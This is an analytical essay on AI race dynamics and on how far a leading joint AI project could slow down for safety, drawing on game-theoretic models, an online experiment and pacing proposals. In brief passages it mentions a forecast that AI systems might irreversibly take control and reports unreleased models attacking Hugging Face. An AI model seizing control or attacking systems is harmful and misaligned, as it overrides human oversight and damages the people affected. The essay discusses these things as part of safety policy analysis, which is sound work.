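Complete ignorance is always safest. A team that doesn't know where it stands weighs the average benefit of cutting corners, which is often too small to be worth the risk. A leader that knows its rival is right behind it has to cut safety a great deal. Armstrong and his co-authors summarise this by saying that danger rises with information, but they also discuss the exception in the third row. Where enmity and µ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

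These averages can mislead a project whose rival is far behind. With *e* = 1, µ = 1.5 and an actual gap of 1.2, two ignorant teams would each choose a safety level of 0.75, leaving a 25 percent chance of disaster. If they knew the gap, the leader would choose complete safety. Knowing the gap therefore raises the risk when rivals are close but lowers it when they are far apart. Teams can't really stay ignorant anyway, now that CAISI and Epoch publish scores for the main developers' models.

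### A race without a finish line

AI development may have no endpoint at which somebody wins. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) call the case for a definite endpoint speculative and describe the alternative as a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead. They cite economic work on such races and conclude that the larger a front-runner's lead, the less incentive it has to trade safety for speed. That would extend the older model's main lesson to races with no endpoint.

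A newer model casts doubt on this. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that develop AI indefinitely. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (its maximum). The frontier is the leading firm's capability. The *safety threshold* is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a fixed speed *g*, between zero and one, whereas a danger threshold is a fixed level of capability.

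*D* is the frontier's distance above the safety threshold, and *G* is the capability gap between the two firms. At or below the threshold there is no risk. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate called the *hazard*, which stays the same or rises as *D* grows. A pause doesn't remove the risk at once, since a model that is already too strong stays dangerous until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns profit at the rate

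exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability), with α > β > 0.

Each unit of a firm's own progress therefore adds α to the logarithm of its profit, and each unit of its rival's progress subtracts β.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the *racing profile*, both firms always go at full speed. In the *pacing profile*, the firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader chooses the best moment to slow down, which may be never. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, both move at speed *g*, the same speed as safety, and run no risk. If they are level but slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because the wait would be long, costly and dangerous throughout.

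The paper's main theorem shows when each profile is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing its own plan. Whether a profile is an equilibrium depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual hazard.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing. Firms that are level on the threshold never pace for good. |
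| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not racing |

A firm that races instead of moving with safety gains an extra 1 − *g* units of capability per unit of time. If both firms race, each of those units is worth only α − β, because the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. When the hazard is below α − β, the firms prefer racing together to pacing together. But a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up the full α per unit. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, the firms would therefore rather pace together, but neither will slow down if it expects the other to keep racing.

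### Why a leader may race although its rival is behind

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example in the middle range, with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader is at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower is at 0.10. If the leader slows to the speed of safety progress, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time.

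Whether the leader slows down depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. If both firms would then race, slowing first gives the leader a total payoff of 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, while racing at once gives 0.3448, about 1.5 percent more. The slowdown provides a short period without risk, but it uses up the lead and only delays the race. If the follower would pace after drawing level, the formula in the appendix puts the payoff from the same slowdown at about 0.370, and the leader would choose it.

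A longer lead doesn't make slowing worthwhile against a rival that always races. Even if the lead were so long that the follower never caught up, moving safely forever would be worth only 0.333 to the leader. If the rival would also adopt the safe pace after drawing level, a longer lead still makes slowing less attractive. The benefit of slowing comes mainly from the period when both move safely, and a leader that is far in front has to wait longer for it. With the numbers above, slowing becomes worth less than racing once the lead exceeds about 0.29. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in general, widening the gap never makes a racing leader slow down, whereas in Armstrong's model it does.

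This leader races because better AI systems earn more money, not because it fears being overtaken. Nobody in the model can move faster than a leader at full speed, so a leader that races always stays in front. Fudenberg and Koh derive the upper cutoff from the problem of a leader whose follower never catches up, and if the hazard is constant, a monopolist would have the same cutoff. A longer lead can't remove this motive, because it doesn't come from the rival.

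Similarly, the earlier *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that even a monopolist advances until the extra profit no longer justifies the extra risk, assuming that a firm that stops can never restart. Competition can push the frontier further, but a firm would take some of the risk even without a rival.

Researchers disagree about how much of the pressure to move fast would remain without competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) attributes nearly all of it to competition. In its main case, labs put 50 percent of their resources into research when they compete for a prize that depends on speed, and 0.33 percent when they don't. But the paper assumes the 50 percent figure and sets the strength of the competition to match it, so the comparison can't show how strong competition is in reality.

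The numbers in Fudenberg and Koh's example can't be read as months either, because the example uses a discount rate of 3 per unit of time. For a firm that discounts future profits at 10 percent a year, one unit would be 30 years. The example shows the direction of an incentive, but not how large a lag would be sufficient.

Faster safety research can stop racing from being an equilibrium in cases where a longer lead can't. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper cutoff from 1 to 0.8, and the racing profile is no longer an equilibrium. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows slowly enough with *D*, racing remains an equilibrium however close *g* comes to the maximum speed. Still, a joint project could fund safety research directly, while the firms in the model can only wait for it.

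### Models that the rival can't see

Fudenberg and Koh model internal use before a release as a fixed lag *L* between building a system and deploying it. During the lag, the system is invisible to the rival and creates neither profit nor risk.

Suppose two firms are level and both are pacing. One secretly starts to race, and the other notices only after *L* units of time and then races too. By then the cheating firm has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps because both firms now move at the same speed. The longer the other firm takes to notice, the larger this lead and the stronger the temptation to cheat.

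In the middle range of hazard, pacing survives only if the lag is below some limit, provided the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, the limit is about 0.61 units of time, and a firm that cheated for that long would gain a lead of 0.30. Pacing survives any lag if the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, but doesn't survive even a short lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff.

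Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies, so that rivals learn about new systems before release. A joint project could invite evaluators in, but it couldn't make a secret military program do the same. The calculation also starts with two equal firms, so it applies best when the outsider is close to the leader. If the outsider is years behind, the lead is probably large enough to allow for its hidden progress.

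This result is compatible with the older finding that ignorance is safer, because the older finding concerns information about a rival's position and this one concerns information about its actions. In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do, so learning that a rival is close only makes it cut safety more. In the newer model, the firms keep watching each other's actions and can respond to a breach, which makes it possible for them to hold back together.

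### Which answer applies to a joint project

The models disagree because they assume different goals for the leader. In Armstrong's model, the leader wants a safe win and gains nothing from a wider margin, so once it's sure of finishing first, it spends the rest of its lead on precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's, more capability always brings more profit, so a leader may be careless even without race pressure. Armstrong's rule is the better guide to race pressure because that is what the model is about.

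Neither model covers the possibility that an outsider causes harm while still behind. Armstrong's model ends when the first team finishes, and in Fudenberg and Koh's the hazard depends only on how far the frontier has advanced.

The assumption of equal top speeds fits small outsiders worst. In Fudenberg and Koh, a follower at full speed closes a gap *G* in *G*/(1 − *g*) units of time if the leader develops safely at speed *g*. A program short of compute can't develop that fast. If its top speed is *f*, it needs *G*/(*f* − *g*), and it never catches up if *f* is no higher than *g*. In the example, a follower with a top speed of 0.6 would need a full unit of time to catch up, five times as long as a follower with a top speed of 1. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds a smaller difference with a model that includes copying. In that model, a follower six months behind a halted leader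 catches up in 4.4 months if it has equal compute, and in 12 months with the weaker research capacity that Gan assumes.

So the equal-speed assumption makes a small or sanctioned state look more threatening than it is, but it makes less difference to the leader's own motives. If the hazard is constant and the follower is too slow to catch up, the leader still races whenever the hazard is below (1 − *g*)α. There is also no prospect of a safe joint pace, which can persuade a leader in the middle range to slow down, because the follower never catches up. Only its own fear of disaster would then restrain a commercial leader with weak rivals.

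Whether a joint project would behave like that depends on who runs it. Fudenberg and Koh assume firms that maximise profit, though they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The firms in their model count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else. Governments answer to the people who would be harmed, so they have more reason to count that harm. They might also gain less from each month saved than a company that depends on sales of its newest model. Both differences make a public project more likely to use a long lead for safety, although a consortium owned largely by AI companies might act much like one big firm.

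*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two governments that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or to pause. Near parity, racing is the only stable outcome unless the governments consider a catastrophe sufficiently worse than defeat. With a larger gap, it can also be stable for the leader to pause while the follower keeps racing, because the leader is likely to win anyway and has more to lose from a disaster than from the delay. This result supports Armstrong's view that a lead makes restraint easier. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its model allows only a full race or a complete pause, so it can't show how much a leader would slow down.

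The payoffs in this model also help to interpret *e*. Let a safe win be worth 1, a rival's safe win 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C*. Rescaled so that a catastrophe is worth 0 and a win is worth 1, these values give an enmity of

*e* = *W* / (1 + *C*).

If losing wipes out the whole benefit of winning (*W* = 1) and a catastrophe is as bad as a win is good (*C* = 1), *e* is 0.5. If a catastrophe is four times as bad, *e* falls to 0.2, and a lead equal to a fifth of the delay that complete safety causes is enough. The required lead depends on the follower's enmity, so the outside government's own opinion of the danger can change it. If complete safety takes a year, persuading that government to raise its estimate of *C* from 1 to 4 would cut the required lead from six months to about ten weeks.

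## Whether a program that is behind gives up or takes more risk

The follower in Armstrong's model either overtakes by cutting safety or lets the leader win. A real program can also stop spending money on a race it expects to lose, and if a distant outsider did that, the joint project would have no rival to race. But an outsider that expects to lose has less reason to be careful. Economists have studied the decision to stop since the 1980s, using models of firms racing for a patent. The evidence that followers take more risks is newer and weaker.

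### Why a tiny lead can be enough

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes two firms trying to make the same discovery. The first to succeed gets the patent, and the other gets nothing. A firm's chance of success in any month rises with the total time it has spent on the research. The patent would repay one firm's costs, but if both firms stay in until the discovery, both expect to lose money.

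Suppose one firm starts a week before the other. The follower should quit immediately, even though its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. As the firms gain experience, each approaches a point where it would profit even against a rival that never leaves. The leader reaches that point a week earlier, and from then on it will certainly stay. The follower would still expect a loss, so it would have to quit. It can foresee this from the start, so it has no reason to spend anything in the meantime.

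The argument holds for any lead, however small, as long as the follower can't *leapfrog* the leader, meaning overtake it in accumulated progress. The follower can't do so in this version because both firms gain experience at the same speed and the leader never pauses.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reach a similar result for a race to a finishing line. The winner often behaves exactly as if it were the only player, and competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all. A joint project in that position could choose its pace as though the outsider didn't exist. But who wins also depends on how much each side values the prize and how efficiently it makes progress, so an outsider that values the prize enough might not be the one to quit.

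### What keeps a follower in the race

A small lead no longer makes the follower give up once the follower can make progress unseen. In another version of the model by Fudenberg and colleagues, firms move in steps and see each other's progress one period late. In each period, a firm can take one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost of one. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has taken more steps wins, and chance decides an exact tie.

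Say the patent is worth 20, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader were certain to take one step, the follower could take two and get an even chance of the patent, worth 10, at a cost of 3. If the leader were certain to take two, the follower would quit, and the leader would have paid for a second step it didn't need. Both therefore need to be unpredictable, and with these numbers the follower quits 80 percent of the time and the leader takes two steps 70 percent of the time.

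A follower two or more steps behind always quits. Even a surprise double step would leave the follower behind, and the leader could then respond. Making the patent more valuable doesn't change this, although it makes closer followers more persistent. The lead that discourages a follower therefore depends on how much ground the follower can make up before the leader notices. If the joint project learned of an outsider's progress within weeks, a small lead might be enough to discourage the outsider. A military program that could hide a year of work would have reason to continue from much further back.

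A leader two steps ahead also develops at the slower, cheaper pace. It doesn't need to go faster to keep the follower out, because it could speed up as soon as the follower returned. A joint project could likewise develop slowly without encouraging a distant outsider to compete, as long as the outsider believed the project would speed up if necessary. A public promise to stay slow whatever happened would weaken that belief.

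Luck can also keep followers in the race. Fudenberg and colleagues split the research into a preliminary invention followed by a development stage. A follower that makes the preliminary invention first takes the lead, and the former leader may then quit. The equivalent in AI might be a training method that needs far less compute. Distillation wouldn't have this effect, because copying the leader's model can't put a program ahead of the leader.

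When progress depends partly on luck, discouragement can also be gradual. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. A distant outsider might therefore slow down instead of closing its program, and speed up again if the joint project let it get closer.

All these results depend on research being expensive and on the winner taking the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, development is free and a firm profits from progress even when it is behind, so the follower never has a reason to stop.

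### An experiment on falling behind

The most direct evidence that followers take more risks comes from Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, paired them, and asked each to run a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points that round, whatever the other player did. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

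The winner, or both players in a tie, then risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing those earnings.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data, and neither held up. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. In the 10 percent group, which they added later, the figure was 64 percent. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice among gambles, to predict their choices in the race, but it did not.

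The lack of difference between the two higher-risk groups also fits poorly with the theory behind the experiment. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) predicts that players in a short race with the same speed advantage mostly switch to safe development once the risk passes about 78 percent. The participants showed no such switch between 60 and 90 percent.

The result about falling behind came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers chose after seeing their predictions fail. It is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of a player's position depended on what both players had just done. The table shows the effect of being one step further behind, calculated from the coefficients of the fullest statistical model.

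| Choices in the previous round | Odds of choosing Unsafe, per step further behind |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | multiplied by 1.34 |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | multiplied by 1.08 |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | multiplied by 0.84 |
| Both chose Unsafe | multiplied by 0.81 |

The effect in the first row would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to 57 percent. It is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.113). But the estimates for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves suggest that those further behind were slightly less likely to choose it again. Players chose Unsafe more often than Safe overall, so rounds in which both had just played safely were a minority.

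Players responded much more clearly to what their rival did. When a player had chosen Safe and the rival Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high as when both had chosen Safe. An increase of that size would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that even this association may not be causal. Still, it suggests that an outsider might react more to signs that the joint project was cutting corners than to how far ahead the project was.

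The game can't show whether a distant state would give up, because its players had no option to stop. It also made risk-taking unusually safe for losing players, since only winners and tied players could suffer a setback. A state whose unsafe system failed would suffer the damage whatever its place in the race. Both players could also move equally fast, so the gap could grow by at most half a step per round, unlike the gap facing a state with a thousandth of the leader's compute. The evidence applies best to two well-matched rivals, and even for them it is weak, because the players were strangers competing for £2 rather than governments.

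### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states racing for a lasting military or political advantage from a new technology. Each state gains knowledge over time, partly by luck, and must decide whether to deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. More powerful versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can win without any risk.

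A simplified case shows the laggard's choice. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. Deploying now wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise fails, in which case the leader wins anyway. Let winning be worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1, where *e* is enmity as in Armstrong's model. Waiting is then worth −*e*, and deploying is worth −*d* − *e*(1 − *w* − *d*). Deploying is better when

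*w*/*d* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

At *e* = 0.2, the program that is behind gambles only if it is more than four times as likely to win as to cause a disaster. At *e* = 0.5, it gambles if winning is more likely than disaster. At *e* = 0.9, it gambles as long as disaster is less than nine times as likely as winning.

In the full model, the laggard also considers whether it might catch up by waiting. Stafford and colleagues find that it waits at least until it has caught up if its enmity is low, or if its technology is weak enough, however hostile it is. In these cases, a close race is usually more dangerous than an uneven one. If the laggard is both hostile and fairly capable, it gambles while it is behind. Catching up then makes the laggard safer, because it can get the same performance from a version of the technology it understands better. These results hold only for some values of the model's other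 risks.

A longer lead therefore doesn't always reduce the danger. It helps if it leaves a hostile outsider too weak to win even by skipping safety precautions, but growing from a tiny lead to a moderate one could make a careful rival desperate enough to take more risk. The leader may then also deploy sooner, to end the race before the rival causes a disaster.

China comes closest to the capable laggard in this model, if relations are hostile enough. A friendly mid-sized state would have neither the enmity nor the capability to gamble. A sanctioned state is harder to place, because its enmity may be very high while its chance of winning is very low. The joint project would need to know how low that chance is, and couldn't learn this from test scores alone.

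The laggard in the model can refuse to deploy its technology but can't close its research program, because progress is free and happens at a fixed average rate. Stafford and colleagues think a race in which the laggard could give up would look quite different, with the most effort and corner-cutting around the point where it is about to quit. If they are right, an outside program might be most reckless shortly before it stops competing.

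### What an outside state wants

Patent races assume that coming second is worthless. A state may also want AI to defend itself, to impress its citizens or neighbours, or to avoid depending on another country. Let *V* be the extra benefit of coming first, *p* the chance of doing so, *v* the benefit of having its own system whatever its rank, and *c* the cost of continuing. The state carries on if

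*pV* + *v* > *c*.

A long lead pushes *p* towards zero but doesn't remove *v*. Fast following also lowers *c*, so even a modest benefit can keep a small program going.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest historical case of states continuing a race after another state had won it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Britain tested one in 1952, after a 1946 US law had ended most of the two countries' wartime nuclear cooperation. Neither country could be first, but a bomb was still useful for deterrence, and Britain also wanted one that didn't depend on the United States.

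The Soviet program to land people on the Moon continued after the American landing in 1969, and two more launches of its giant rocket failed. The government abandoned the program in the mid-1970s, by which time space stations had become the focus of Soviet crewed spaceflight. The program took about five years to stop, even though much of the value of a Moon landing had come from being first.

A model that finds security flaws in software is useful even to the country in tenth place, especially against a neighbour in twentieth, but automated AI research may be worth much more to whoever gets it first. A state that is years behind might therefore stop trying to overtake the joint project but keep an AI program, using its chips to adapt open-weight models instead of training its own from scratch.

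Independence is probably the hardest motive for a long lead to remove. After the Mythos 5 cutoff, a state has a reason to keep its own developers employed even if their models are mediocre. A state that wants prestige can get it more easily by having the best model in a region or language. A state that wants security may care more about its neighbour's program than the joint project's, in which case its decision to continue or stop would not depend on the project's lead.

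Some programs could still end because of their cost. Stafford and colleagues expect most states to switch to other technologies or sources of strategic advantage before research becomes too expensive to sustain, but they make an exception for weapons that seem essential to security.

The joint project could also offer the outsider something in return for stopping. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact might suit a state that mainly wants the economic benefits of AI, but it would appeal less to one that wants independence, because the state would have to rely on the leader to keep sharing.

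## How much slowing down a lead allows

A joint project can slow down even if an outsider won't stop, but only for as long as its lead lasts. Kumari reports that Amodei accepts this limit on his own proposal. His plan begins with independent evaluators working inside the companies and ends with worldwide coordination. The limit matters most at the stage in between, when companies in democratic countries coordinate and China stays outside, which is roughly the position a joint project would be in.

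### Promises that depend on a lead

Amodei's company, Anthropic, had already made one of its safety promises depend on a lead. It used to promise to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise in February with narrower ones. Anthropic will now delay development if it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. A highly capable model is roughly one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

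Anthropic's policy doesn't define a significant lead in months, so someone who thinks no lead is ever sufficient could follow it without pausing. Anthropic also promises to delay if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither promise requires a delay if a careless competitor is close behind, although that is when race pressure is greatest.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes two reasons for Anthropic's policy change. Anthropic thinks that less responsible developers could take the lead if it stopped alone. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a costly pause.

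A joint project with the same rule would behave very differently towards different outsiders. It could easily show that a mid-sized state several years behind won't soon have a comparable model, but it might never get clear evidence of this about a secret military program that was just as far behind.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper with two scenarios for the US-China contest, says the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tighten chip controls and stop Chinese firms from distilling American models. It describes the present lead as "at least several months". Anthropic argues that a longer lead would help safety by reducing race pressure, which can also make governments hesitate to regulate.

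Anthropic doesn't base the 12-to-24-month lead on an estimate of how long safety work takes. Slowing down would use up some of that lead, and in Anthropic's preferred scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, so nobody has used much of it that way.

### The arithmetic of spending a lead

A rough calculation, which comes from none of these documents, shows how much delay a lead can pay for. Measure capability in months of progress at the project's full speed. The project leads by *L* months and slows to a fraction *p* of full speed, while the outsider advances at a fraction *q* of that same speed. The project then loses *q* − *p* months of its lead every month, and falls 1 − *p* months behind where it would otherwise have been. So

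months until the two are level = *L* / (*q* − *p*)

delay gained = *L*(1 − *p*) / (*q* − *p*)

An outsider that has kept a steady lag has been matching the leading project's speed, so *q* starts at 1. Suppose the project has a seven-month lead and slows to half speed. The outsider catches up after 14 months, during which the project makes seven months of progress and gains seven months for safety work. If the outsider runs at only three-quarters of the project's original speed, it takes 28 months to catch up and the project gains 14 months.

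| Project's speed | Outsider at full speed | Outsider at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete stop) | level after 7 months, 7 gained | level after 9.3 months, 9.3 gained |
| 0.25 | level after 9.3 months, 7 gained | level after 14 months, 10.5 gained |
| 0.5 | level after 14 months, 7 gained | level after 28 months, 14 gained |
| 0.75 | level after 28 months, 7 gained | never level |

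If the outsider runs at full speed, the project gains exactly seven months of delay, however it spreads them. It can stop completely for seven months or run at three-quarters speed for 28. If the outsider is slower, a gentle slowdown gains more delay than a complete stop, and a project that slows only to the outsider's speed can keep that pace indefinitely without losing any of its lead. Chip controls that reduce *q* can therefore allow a permanent slowdown, while a longer lead allows only a longer temporary one.

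A sensible project would stop slowing down before the outsider caught up. If it wants to keep three months of its seven-month lead in reserve, it can delay by only four months when the outsider is moving at full speed. Estimates of the Chinese lag differ by about three months, and a project that overestimated its lead by that much would have no reserve left after the delay.

The lead is much longer against a sanctioned state that trains its own models. By the earlier estimate, a state with a thousandth of the leader's compute lags by 26 months, so the project could run at half speed for more than four years before the state caught up. A state that adapts open-weight models can't overtake the project unless the publisher of those models does, so the project's lead over the publisher is the one that matters.

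### Whether the outsider slows down too

An outsider that copies the leader has less to copy when the leader slows down. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't quickly copy the leader.

These figures put rough limits on how long China would take to reach a halted American frontier. Chinese developers would need six or seven months if they kept their present speed, and 13 or 14 months if they lost everything they gain from copying. The actual time is probably in between, because they could keep learning from existing American models for a while, though less and less as they caught up.

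Other estimates fall in the same range. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, puts the present lead at four to eight months and the time to catch a halted United States at about a year. Another estimate from 2026 assumes a six-month lag and puts the catch-up time at 10 to 14 months. The agreement is weaker support than it appears, because these are judgments, mostly by people who favour some form of pacing, and they rely on much the same evidence about distillation. They also haven't been tested, since the United States has never halted frontier development.

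If an outsider seven months behind would take a year to catch a halted leader, the lead allows 12 months of delay. Suppose a share *a* of the outsider's full-speed progress comes from its own work and the rest is proportional to the leader's speed. When the leader runs at a fraction *p* of full speed, the outsider runs at *q* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*, and the gap closes by *a*(1 − *p*) months each month. With a lead of *L* months, the leader therefore gains *L*/*a* months of delay at any reduced speed. In this example, *a* is 7/12, or about 0.58. At half speed, the leader would also gain 12 months of delay, but the outsider would take 24 months to draw level.

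Better defences against distillation don't add to this benefit. They lengthen the lead, but Chinese developers then lose less from a slowdown. With or without better defences, the project gets at most 13 or 14 months. The defences may also stop working. ChinaTalk reports OpenAI's finding that testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent, but it also cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

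One objection is that an American slowdown would hardly affect Chinese developers, because they stay close by using their chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk argues against this on the grounds that laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, so they should find more efficient methods too, and that American laboratories can adopt the methods Chinese ones publish. This argument is weaker for a state program that publishes nothing.

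An outsider might also slow down by choice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* presents an economic model of three labs that share the risk of a catastrophe. When one lab almost stops its research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that would come from putting all three labs under the same limit. The response depends on the size of the winner's prize, and with a smaller prize the rivals may speed up instead. The model describes companies in one industry, so it gives a joint project little reason to expect a hostile state to slow down.

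### Limiting research or delaying releases

ChinaTalk considers two ways to slow American AI. A government could limit the compute that companies put into research, or their use of AI to automate it. Or it could let them keep building but make them wait longer before releasing each new model. ChinaTalk expects the first policy to shrink the American lead without eliminating it, and the second to preserve or even widen the lead.

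Cutting a lab's research compute slows its research by a smaller percentage than the cut itself. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so halving the compute leaves about 71 percent of the speed, and halving the speed requires cutting compute by three-quarters. Parrack's estimate of how much extra compute speeds up research fits the same rule. With a seven-month lead, a project that halved its research compute could continue for about two years before an outsider working at full speed caught up.

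Release delays work differently because the project keeps improving its models privately. Suppose Chinese developers gain about six months from following American models, and American companies hold every new model for an extra six months. Chinese developers would then get new models to learn from about six months later, so the balance between the best models on each side may hardly change. American companies would lose some revenue, but ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

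A release delay protects only against dangers that begin with release. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were unreleased, as IFP notes, so a longer wait before release wouldn't have prevented the attack. A joint project that worries about losing control of its systems also has to slow what it builds and uses internally. If it mainly worries about members of the public misusing its models, a release delay may be enough and would use up little of the lead.

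Delays would probably hurt small outsiders more than China. A state that buys access to the project's models, or relies on companies that copy them, would be set back by the full length of the delay. It might respond by investing more in its own program, though it would still be short of chips.

### What pacing rules could look like

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could start pacing alone, without waiting for an agreement with China. It proposes four kinds of rules, which it would combine or replace as regulators became more capable.

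| Rule | What AI companies would have to do |
|---|---|
| Pause | Use all their compute to serve outside customers |
| Compute shares | Use at least 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish |
| Older research tools | Use only models that are at least nine months old for AI research |
| Risk limit | Keep the risk of an existential catastrophe, as outside assessors estimate it, below a limit such as 1% a month |

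The second rule would leave 5 percent of compute for making models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent would, for an effective total of 10 percent. If companies now spend about half their compute on capability research, as Gan assumes, that is a fivefold cut. Under the square-root rule, progress would slow to about 45 percent of full speed. A seven-month lead would then last about 13 months against an outsider at full speed, or nearly 22 months if the outsider slows as in the 12-month estimate.

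The rule makes companies publish their safety research because a regulator can't easily tell it apart from capability research. A company that has to share its findings gains no advantage by cheating. But outsiders can read the findings too, so publication could help an outside program catch up. A joint project could avoid this by letting its members inspect one another's research in private.

The nine-month rule would limit the project's researchers to tools at least nine months old. The best model of an outsider seven months behind is about as good as the project's best model of seven months ago, so the outsider's researchers might have slightly better tools. If the true Chinese lag is nine or ten months, as it may be once hidden American models are counted, the two would have about equally good tools. Against an outsider three years behind, the rule would slow the project somewhat but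 still leave it with much better tools.

The AI Futures Project gives reasons for pacing without China. China may follow because it also wants safe AI, and the experience would help if the two countries later agreed to pace together. If China doesn't follow, the United States can slow down for a while and speed up again before it loses the lead. The AI Futures Project expects such pacing to gain a year or so at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

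It also gives an example of how much the time might help, using numbers it describes as very uncertain. In its example, AI developed at full speed would take a year and a half to go from automating all coding to surpassing top human experts at virtually everything, with a 75 percent chance that AI systems irreversibly take control. With the risk limit in force, that chance might fall to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. That is still a terrible risk, but the reduction would be well worth one year.

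### What a month is worth when AI does the research

The amount of capability gained in a month can change once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. In Gan's model, for example, capability runs from 0, when a model can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Better models speed up research, which is ten times as productive at the end as at the start for the same compute. Compute also doubles every six months. At full speed, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months, with the first half taking about 15.

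Gan's equations also give the position of a rival that follows the same path three months later.

| Month | Leader | Rival three months behind | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The rival stays three months behind throughout, but the capability gap grows to about 12 times its original size. When the leader surpasses human scientists in every field, this rival is halfway there, and one seven months behind is a quarter of the way. A lag of a few months may seem unimportant today, but it could later mean that the two programs have very different kinds of system.

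This means a project loses almost nothing by waiting a month too long at the start, but could fall far behind by doing so near the end. The leader gains about 0.01 on the scale in the first month and 0.25 in the last month, as much as in the first 11 months together.

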